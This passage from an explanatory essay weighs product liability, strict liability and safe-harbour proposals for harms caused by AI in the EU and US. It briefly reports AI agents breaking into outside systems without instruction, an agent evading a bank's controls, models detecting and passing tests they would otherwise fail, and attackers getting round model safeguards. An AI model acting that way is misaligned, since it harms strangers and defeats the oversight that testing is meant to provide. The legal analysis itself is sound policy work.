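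Wrong information may be excluded too. Under the old Directive, the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for bad health advice it printed. Wagner thinks the same applies to a chatbot under the new Directive, even if its advice is grossly wrong and makes the user ill. He relies on a passage in the preamble stating that information is not a product. A court might still distinguish a chatbot from a newspaper, since the faulty advice comes from software, which is now a product. An agent that deletes a family's photographs is an easier case for liability, because the harm comes from an action the software took and not just from information it gave.

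The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims outside product liability. According to Wagner, it would have given people suing under national fault-based rules a right to evidence and a presumption of causation. The EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), and Wagner approves of the decision. Others want to revive the idea, especially since the agent break-ins of 2026. Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the parliament's centrist parties were openly divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back. A Green member made a comparison with phone chargers, arguing that we never call one innovative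 when it explodes in someone's house.

### How member states treat the defence

Many states will miss the 9 December deadline for turning the Directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Lanphear and colleagues found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

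Germany has since implemented the Directive. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release, announced that week that the law had passed. It covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is still behind. Its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a late state implements the Directive, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

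Most national drafts keep the development-risk defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion of the defence and that Hungary limits it for medicines used as instructed. A person injured by an undetectable fault could therefore win a claim in Finland that would fail in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which might make the presumption easier to obtain. The Directive does not expressly allow states to vary that rule, so the change may be challenged in court.

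Germany keeps the defence for most products but denies it to makers of approved products that contain genetically modified organisms. Wagner explains that the risks of genetic engineering are especially hard to predict. The same is true of advanced AI, and Article 18 would let a state exclude the defence for AI too if it showed that the measure was proportionate and in the public interest. The state would have to notify the Commission first and might have to wait six months. Wagner sees no reason to extend the exclusion to other kinds of product. He thinks a country that excludes the defence at all should exclude it for every product, but the Directive prevents states that have always had the defence from doing that. His concern about treating industries unequally is fair, but he doesn't explain why unpredictability justifies an exception for modified organisms and not for AI.

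### The American duty to test

American courts deal with the same problem under the name "state of the art". The phrase can mean the safest design that was feasible at the time of sale or, as here, the best knowledge then available. In most states a company is not liable for a danger that nobody could have known about. New Jersey's highest court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), holding that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if it had been undiscoverable. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle*, the court limited that decision to the circumstances of the case, but still required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available.

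A company cannot protect itself by choosing not to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), another asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that their research must match the danger. The Restatement of Torts treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Massachusetts adopted a similar rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Many courts do not accept failure to test as a separate claim, so the plaintiff has to connect it to a missing warning, careless conduct or a defective design. For a design claim, the plaintiff often also has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

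The word "reasonable" makes the American rule easier on developers than the European one. Consider again a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks. If a court decided that 100,000 test tasks were reasonable, those tests would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault:

100,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01

If no test could have found the defect, a court would probably not treat the developer as having known about it, unless that type of failure was already familiar. To be excused in Europe, the developer would have to prove that nobody could have found the defect by any accessible method, however many test tasks it took.

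The American rule also brings back the question of how much testing is enough. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks, such as NIST's AI risk management framework, could already carry legal weight because American courts judge companies by reasonable practice. A plaintiff could use such a framework to show that a developer ignored a whole category of danger. It would help much less in proving that the developer should have run 10 million tests instead of 100,000.

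The plaintiff usually also has to show what the missing test would have found. In the asbestos cases, lawyers could point to medical studies of sick workers, but an AI model that recognises when it is being tested might have passed the missing test. The perverse effect is therefore a more serious problem in the United States than in Europe. A plaintiff's best answer may be the duty to warn. If a developer knows that its tests cannot reliably detect deception, it can tell customers so before they let the model handle their money.

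## Should developers be liable without fault for what cannot be tested?

Strict liability for AI is attractive because the developer has to pay for the harm its system causes, however well it tested the system. Disputes over what a missing test would have found then matter much less. If nobody can say what adequate testing is, courts could make whoever creates the risk pay without having to settle that question.

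Under either negligence or strict liability, somebody has to decide how much to test. In a negligence case, a jury decides after the accident whether the developer should have spent another $50 million on tests. Under strict liability, the developer decides beforehand, knowing it will pay for any disaster the tests might have prevented. The developer is probably a better judge than a jury, because it knows its model and can experiment on it. A developer that cannot estimate the risk is also guessing, but people harmed by a wrong guess at least have a claim.

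Support for strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, was growing by October 2026, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had urged Congress to adopt it at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) explains that he prefers existing liability laws to new rules. Those laws mostly require the victim to prove fault or a defect, so his position is further from strict liability than this quotation suggests.

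### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous (older cases call them "ultrahazardous"). The rule grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case decided in 1868. A mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine, and he had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. The rule covers blasting because rock can fly in the wrong direction even when the blaster does everything right.

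The second edition of the Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity belongs in this group. Courts weigh the factors together, and no single one is decisive.

| Factor | Training and testing a frontier model | Releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Several developers' models have broken into outside systems during tests | High for a model that can hack, low for most everyday uses |
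| Harm likely to be great | Mostly minor so far, but an escaped model could attack a hospital | Possibly very great, if the model helps someone make a weapon |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Doubtful, because a developer can keep dangerous tests offline | Likely, because people keep finding ways around safeguards |
| Uncommon activity | Yes, only a few companies do it | Doubtful, because millions of people use the models |
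| Unsuitable place | Relevant if the test machines can reach the internet | Hardly applies, because the customers are everywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed | Disputed, and different for each use |

For training, the main difficulty is whether care could have removed the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. Hugging Face would face the same problem if it sued over the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless would make it harder to argue that care would not have helped.

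Common usage makes it harder to argue for strict liability for release. The third Restatement, from 2010, reduces the six factors to two requirements. An activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An activity can be in common usage even if only a few companies carry it out, and the Restatement's example is supplying electricity to most buildings in a town. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would further weaken the argument for strict liability.

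He also notes that courts generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In 1985 Oregon's highest court refused to apply it to a gun maker because the danger came from misuse of the guns. That reasoning protects a developer whose customer uses a model to commit fraud. It fits less well when an agent breaks into a company without being told to, because the user may have done nothing wrong.

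Finally, the rule traditionally covers injuries and property damage, so it may not cover stolen data or purely financial losses. A court would therefore probably refuse to call frontier AI abnormally dangerous, although testing a model's hacking ability on internet-connected machines might come close to qualifying. A legislature, however, can declare that the rule applies.

### What happened to strict liability for aircraft

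Nobody could fully control early flight. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd that rushed in after him trampled the plants. The court held him liable for the damage the crowd caused as well as the damage he caused himself. Going up in a balloon was lawful, but he could not steer it, and he should have expected a crowd wherever he landed.

A century later, American legislators treated aeroplanes in much the same way. A 1922 model law, which about twenty states adopted, made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground whether or not they had been negligent. In 1938 the first Restatement classed aviation as ultrahazardous at that stage of its development, because even a well-built and carefully flown aeroplane might crash.

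As flying became safer and more common, most of those states dropped the rule and most courts returned to requiring proof of negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane ran out of fuel and landed on a garage in Seattle. Washington's highest court held that the garage's owner had to prove negligence, just as the victim of a car crash must.

This history is the best precedent for treating strict liability as a stopgap, but it does not show that testing standards ended the need for it. The federal government began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, eleven years before the Restatement called aviation ultrahazardous. Courts in some places abandoned that view after decades of safe flying. Britain still makes aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence. Blasting has had detailed safety standards for generations, and American courts still apply strict liability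 to it.

A temporary law for frontier AI should therefore probably end when the models have a good safety record, not just when someone publishes a standard. That could take a long time, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, whereas each generation of aircraft resembled the previous one closely enough for experience to accumulate.

The old aviation laws also treated passengers differently from people on the ground. In the United States, passengers generally had to prove negligence, whereas strict liability protected people on the ground, who had accepted no risk and could not protect themselves. The same distinction would make sense for AI. A company that hires an AI agent can read the warnings and negotiate a contract, but a stranger whose computers the agent attacks can do neither.

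### Which proposals are really strict?

Politicians and academics use "liability" for different rules. A quick way to tell the rules apart is to ask whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution would still have to pay.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), published on 29 July after the OpenAI break-ins, proposes making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable without fault, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to decipher new research to decide what reasonable care was. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, concedes that the traditional limit of such liability to physical harm is an obstacle, but he thinks courts might stretch the rule or state legislatures might change it.

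In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a draft law for states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be liable if its model caused 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly.

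The ARCH Act exempts customers and ordinary users from liability, and a developer could not use a contract to pass the cost on to them. In a summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

California's SB 53 counts the victims of a single incident, while the ARCH Act totals the deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. A chatbot whose bad advice killed two people a week would pass the Act's threshold of 100 deaths within a year, but if it killed one a week, the 52 families would have to rely on ordinary law.

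The strictest proposal in Congress comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

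Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill on AI agents that hack, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent that is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

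This is a fault test. Capability tests such as AISI's Zero Energy can help establish whether a developer should have known that its agent could hack. It is much harder to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the bill would leave that to the courts.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give victims four kinds of claim. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), two are for negligence, one is for breaking an express promise about the product, and one is strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The strict liability claim still requires the victim to prove a defect.

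*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that a group of senators was negotiating another bill, which would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The senators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which might prevent a state from adopting the ARCH Act.

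| Proposal | Would a careful developer still pay? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Porcaro's | Yes | An argument to courts and state legislatures, July 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Yes, but only for catastrophes | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Yes | Discussion draft in the House, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Only if the product was defective | Senate bill, 2025 |
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | No, if its safeguards were reasonable | Senate bill, autumn 2026 |
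| Senate draft with a duty of care | Probably not | In negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

### When the damage is more than the developer owns

Strict liability is a much weaker incentive once a disaster would bankrupt the developer, because a company cannot lose more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion of assets can choose among three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns, derived from his figures, add each programme's cost to the expected loss.

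| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for everyone, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a better incentive, because a developer that takes more care has a chance of owing nothing. This holds if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer would then choose that programme because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would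 do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

So neither rule leads this developer to take the best precautions. A company with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability. This is a good reason to require developers to hold assets or insurance in proportion to the danger of their models, but it does little to justify preferring negligence.

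Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, suggests making the developer pay before a disaster happens. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, he combines strict liability with punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk too large for anyone to insure. Punitive damages are added to compensation and normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

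Suppose that an agent evades a bank's controls and causes $1 million of damage, and that an accident of this kind had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. A developer with $50 billion could pay only a twentieth of that, so $950 billion would go uncompensated. Dividing by 10,000 gives the extra damages:

$950 billion / 10,000 = $95 million

The developer would pay this on top of the $1 million in compensation. It would then have a reason to prevent the near misses, and would learn from them while it could still pay.

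Punitive damages this large face two serious difficulties. First, the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and here they are 95 times the compensation. Second, courts may consider harm that the plaintiff narrowly escaped, but most of the $1 trillion in harm would have fallen on other people, and the Supreme Court does not allow juries to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case.

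The other difficulty is the estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the true chance were one in a million, the extra damages should be only $950,000. No test can currently measure such a probability, so Weil's proposal would move the untestable risk from the decision about who is liable to the calculation of how much they owe.

### Insuring a risk with no record

Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of past accidents, but they have no such record for disasters caused by AI. Ramakrishnan adds that the risk from general-purpose models is especially hard to insure because they can be misused in so many ways. If insurers refuse to cover it, strict liability might keep out smaller developers and leave only companies that can pay for their own losses or are reckless enough to ignore the risk.

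Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped their liability at the total.

The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Each nuclear site now has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a major accident the operators also give up their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove fault. The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

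An AI version could work without an accurate price for the risk. If six developers each pledged $10 billion, the victims of a disaster at any one of them could draw on $60 billion, and each developer would have a strong reason to care how the others tested their models. But six companies are a small pool, while nuclear operators share the cost across more than 90 reactors.

The nuclear scheme also comes with strict licensing of reactors, whereas an American developer can release a model without a licence. The cap on liability is a subsidy, because any damage above it falls on victims or taxpayers unless Congress decides otherwise. Congress passed the Act for ten years, to give the industry time to build a record. It has since extended the Act repeatedly, most recently to 2065, so a stopgap of this kind may be hard to remove.

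Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with higher minimum cover for models that tests show to be more dangerous. An insurer would want to know how a model behaves before covering it, and would probably demand its own tests. Steam boilers are a good precedent, as American insurers were inspecting them in the 1860s, decades before engineers agreed on a national code. Strict liability could therefore lead to testing standards sooner, although insurers would write them to protect their own money and might neglect harms that never reach a court.

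### Developers that give their models away

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then run a copy, change it and remove its safeguards. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail this practice, because developers would have to pay for harm caused by copies they could not monitor or repair. He also thinks it might lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a hospital's mistakes with its model may prefer to run the service itself.

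The ARCH Act would make a developer liable for five years after publishing a model's weights, but only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable. This concession brings back arguments about foreseeability, which strict liability is supposed to avoid. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests considering strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly published weights, because the developer cannot get them back. It points out that Congress has already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment.

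The comparison with chemicals is only partly fair, since nobody benefits from a chemical spill. Published weights let outside researchers study a model's safety and let companies find weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker does. Ramakrishnan thinks publishing even a model with dangerous hacking abilities could sometimes do more good than harm. Courts can weigh that benefit under negligence law but not under strict liability.

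Strict liability could also have the opposite effect and encourage developers to release their models for download. If an attacker uses a model through the developer's own service, the logs may show what happened. If the attacker downloads a copy, the victim may never find out which model it was. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can therefore make itself harder to sue by allowing downloads, the riskier way to release a model. Under negligence, a jury could hold that choice against the developer, but under strict liability the choice does not help a victim who cannot identify the model.

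### What the victim would still have to prove

Under strict liability, the victim still has to show that the defendant's model caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless or show what a missing test would have found.

Ramakrishnan would give victims some of this advantage without abandoning negligence. When a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer that the developer was careless. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove it took care. Courts already allow similar inferences when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, since this rarely happens unless someone was careless.

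This would work well for conduct that is obviously wrong. It would help a victim of a rare failure less if the developer could show that it had run every test known at the time, and that is the case in which people most want strict liability.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers might withhold useful services. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Millions of people benefit, but a few may use the answers to harm themselves. The developer earns very little from each good answer and would have to pay for every death, so it might train the model to refuse such questions. Weil replies that governments should subsidise socially valuable AI. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered.

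The objection is convincing against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against a rule limited to strangers harmed by an agent's own break-ins, or to disasters on the ARCH Act's scale, because a developer can prevent many of these harms without making the model refuse questions about medicine. Even then, the limits would be hard to draw. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that finds weaknesses in complicated software is abnormally dangerous, or only one that can carry out the whole attack. The ARCH Act draws a similar distinction by covering only models capable of causing a catastrophe, so a court might need evidence from capability tests to decide whether the Act applied.

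### The responsibility gap

Philosophers raise a different problem, which compensation may not solve. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine meets that condition, but the maker of a machine that learns may not, because the machine's behaviour depends on experience that nobody fully supervises. Its user can't control or predict it any better. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

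This resembles the argument about testing, but concerns blame rather than liability. In both, a developer escapes judgement because it could not have known what its machine would do. Strict liability closes the gap for compensation, since the developer pays whether or not anyone could have predicted the harm, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. The philosopher John Danaher has called what remains a "retribution gap", because people who suffer a serious wrong often want someone punished for it.

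Matthias's argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer that cannot predict what its model will do knows this and still chooses whether to release it. A tiger's owner cannot predict when it will bite, but we can still blame him for taking it to a playground. The ARCH Act's findings similarly attribute every catastrophe caused by an AI model to decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it. If those people took a reasonable risk and were unlucky, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many accidents.

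Strict liability could make it harder to find out when someone is at fault. A plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to search a company's files for it, and the company may prefer to settle quickly and keep its files private. Ramakrishnan gives some reason to think plaintiffs would search anyway. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of its own safety staff. Such evidence can increase the damages a jury awards, even under strict liability.

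## Should passing an early test protect a developer in court?

Strict liability would make developers easier to sue. Some lawyers and campaigners want a safe harbour, a rule that would give developers more protection from lawsuits if they have first met a standard. Supporters argue that this would bring testing standards into use sooner, because developers would have a reason to want them. But the first standards may be weak, and courts would still have to treat developers that met them as careful.

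### From no effect to full immunity

| Legal effect of meeting the standard | What happens in court | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The jury does not hear about it | Pennsylvania, for design defects under strict liability |
| Evidence of care | The jury decides how much it is worth | Most American states |
| Presumption | The court assumes that the defendant was careful, or not liable, unless the victim proves otherwise | Texas, for carmakers that meet federal safety standards |
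| Protection from punitive damages | The victim can win compensation but usually nothing extra | Georgia, as a general rule |
| Full immunity | The victim cannot sue | Covid vaccines, with narrow exceptions |

Immunity need not leave victims without compensation. People seriously injured by a Covid vaccine, for example, can apply to a federal compensation fund. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, treats immunity and no-fault compensation as separate policies for AI agents but suggests that governments consider combining them.

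### A partial shield for self-driving cars

A 2025 proposal for self-driving cars would give manufacturers some protection from liability if they conform to private standards such as UL 4600, and some help to people who sue manufacturers that don't. The aim is to get manufacturers to adopt the standards, since none had publicly committed to conform. Conforming costs money, and plaintiffs' lawyers can quote a public commitment against the manufacturer that made it.

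Most of the protection would be against punitive damages. Many American courts already treat compliance with industry standards as good evidence against awarding them, but a company can lose this advantage if it knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. Under the proposal, state legislatures would write the protection into law. The argument is that jurors fear exotic technology and are especially harsh when a product sold as a safety improvement hurts somebody.

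A bar on punitive damages does not reduce victims' compensation. In the *Benavides* case, it would have removed $200 million of the award against Tesla and, with it, most of the deterrent, which is a serious drawback if the company was reckless.

Nobody certifies that a car meets these standards, so a jury would have to decide whether it does. It is unclear how much protection a manufacturer should get if it follows only some of the five main standards, which cover different parts of the problem.

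### Why the sword suits AI better than the shield

Standards for general-purpose AI are based on much less accident experience than the car standards are. The published ones, such as ISO/IEC 42001, mostly cover a company's procedures rather than the safety of its models, so they are a poor basis for legal protection. Protecting developers that follow their own frameworks would be worse, because they could then set the rules that protect them. The audits under the White House Accord have the same weakness.

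An easy test can still be useful to a plaintiff. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of careful developers pass a certain test and 90% of careless ones pass it too. A juror who begins with no opinion should then calculate:

Chance that a developer was careful, if it passed: 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

Chance that a developer was careless, if it failed: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

A juror can learn almost nothing from a developer passing an early test, but failing it is strong evidence against the developer. Skipping the test is weaker evidence, because the developer may have used a better one. Even so, courts could reasonably use early AI standards against developers before using them to protect developers.

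### How California's bill lost its shield

The best-known plan for AI comes from the advocacy group Fathom. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a government sets safety goals and authorises private expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, to write the technical criteria. Developers can then apply for certification, which is supposed to show that they have met a "heightened standard of care".

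Fathom sponsored a California bill along these lines, SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version made certification a defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. By May 2025 the protection was weaker. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced contrary evidence that the court accepted.

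LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the committee held the bill back that month. When the bill returned in January 2026, its official summary no longer mentioned the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists opponents representing both businesses and plaintiffs' lawyers, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California. The trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". In August legislators also removed a planned state commission with the power to write minimum and advanced safety standards, a change that BSA, a software industry group, welcomed.

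Governor Gavin Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Most American courts would probably have treated an audit that way without the law. The wording also covers an audit that a company has *performed*, whatever the results, and these audits examine the company's internal controls rather than the safety of its model. Developers don't have to be audited, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier.

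Other governments are moving slowly too. Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations, due by 1 November 2026, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme, according to Fathom. In Congress, Lori Trahan, who later drafted the CLAIM Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which aims to create a market of independent verifiers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

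### Ohio's stronger offer

An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 keeps the bargain that California dropped. A House committee held hearings on it in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would require applicants for a verifier's licence to name the risks they will test for, define an acceptable level of each and set measurable targets. With the state attorney general's approval, private bodies would therefore set the pass marks that this year's other AI laws leave out.

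In return, a court would presume that the developer of a verified model was not liable for injury or property damage. This protection is stronger than California's presumption of care, which would not help against a strict liability claim because such a claim does not depend on whether the developer took care.

A victim needs "clear and convincing" evidence to overcome the Ohio presumption, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not." The victim has to prove that the developer did something on a fixed list and that this caused the injury. The list covers reckless or deliberate misconduct, misleading the verifier, breaking promises or conditions, failing to disclose new risks, and ignoring a correction that the verifier ordered.

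Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a developer could overlook an obvious fault and still keep its protection if it told its verifier everything it knew. The victim also cannot win by showing that the test was too weak, although people who sue carmakers in Texas can. An AI law needs that exception even more, because its first tests are much more likely to be inadequate.

### What a safe harbour could achieve

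Fathom's main argument is that developers lack certainty, because courts define reasonable care only after somebody is hurt, which is too late to tell them what to do now. Fathom also argues that a juror would struggle to judge whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. Experts who set the standard in advance would know more about AI than the jurors, but less about what would go wrong.

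Protection also gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny. Haykel calls immunity a "carrot" that could encourage companies to be open about their practices. California now offers voluntary assessments with almost no legal reward, which will test whether developers need that incentive. If few apply after 2028, TechNet's complaint will look justified.

Finally, protecting developers who pass a test would create demand for auditors. Industry groups told California legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But Illinois will create the same demand by making audits compulsory, without weakening victims' legal claims.

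Dean Ball, whom Fathom lists as a fellow, considered two bargains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In one, developers accept a central regulator in exchange for complete protection or firm limits on liability. In the other, they get protection if they meet best practices, but they can ignore those practices and rely on insurance instead. Ball likes the second because a start-up with a better idea could still try it. He also warns that courts tend to weaken legal protections over time.

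### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A protected developer has less reason to do more than the test requires. Suppose a model has passed, and another $20 million of safety work would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The work would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, so skipping it would be careless under ordinary negligence law. With full immunity, the developer saves $20 million by skipping it, and other people bear the extra $100 million of expected loss.

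Reputation and regulators would still provide some pressure. Fathom answers that certification should require more than ordinary care, so that a certified developer has already done the extra work. That would largely solve the problem if the verifier could tell what extra work was worth doing, but with a new kind of model it may not know.

Developers could also train a model to pass the certified test without making it safer against anything else. They already have some incentive to do this, and protection from a billion-dollar lawsuit would increase it. Verifiers can respond by writing new tasks for every test and keeping them secret, but a victim who cannot see the test will struggle to show that it was too easy. New tasks also do not help if the model can detect that it is being tested.

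People who never dealt with the developer lose the most from such protection. A reader replied to Ball that when a careless company injures a stranger, the law has to leave the loss with one of them, and the company could have prevented it much more easily. This is a strong objection to immunity and to Ohio's presumption, but it hardly applies to a limit on punitive damages, since the stranger still gets full compensation.

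### Repairing the bargain

The simplest fix is to give certificates an expiry date. Ohio's presumption applies only if the model was verified when the injury happened, and the verifier has to keep monitoring the model. California's 2025 version required verifiers to plan how long a certificate would last and which updates would require a new one. Even one year could be too long for a certificate based on hacking tests, since models beat AISI's hardest simulated network only about eight months after they beat its weakest one.

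A second fix is to withdraw protection from developers that hide evidence or ignore a known failure. Ohio's list does this, but the victim must find the proof in the developer's own files and then meet the higher standard of evidence. It would be fairer to make the developer show that it disclosed what it knew.

Legislators can also limit protection to the risks that the verifier tested. A pass in cybersecurity should not help a developer whose model gives lethal medical advice. Ohio sensibly requires the attorney general to identify the risks "expressly and specifically", but the scope of protection still depends heavily on the wording. A licence that covers "cyberattacks" includes methods that nobody had thought of when the verifier ran the test, while one that covers a list of named methods excludes them.

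Verifiers also need a reason to be strict, because developers choose and pay them. California bars fees that depend on the result. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that in Ohio, a verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified caused the kind of material harm that verification was supposed to prevent, though the attorney general could give it a chance to fix the problem. The developer would still be protected against the first victim's claim, even if the verifier lost its licence after the accident.

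### A pass in January and an attack in April

Suppose a model passes a certified test in January. The test checks whether attackers can get around the model's safeguards and use it to break into company networks. In March, researchers publish a new way around the safeguards. In April, a criminal uses this method to make the model break into a factory's network and wreck $20 million of machinery. The police never find the criminal, so the factory's owner sues the developer for negligence.

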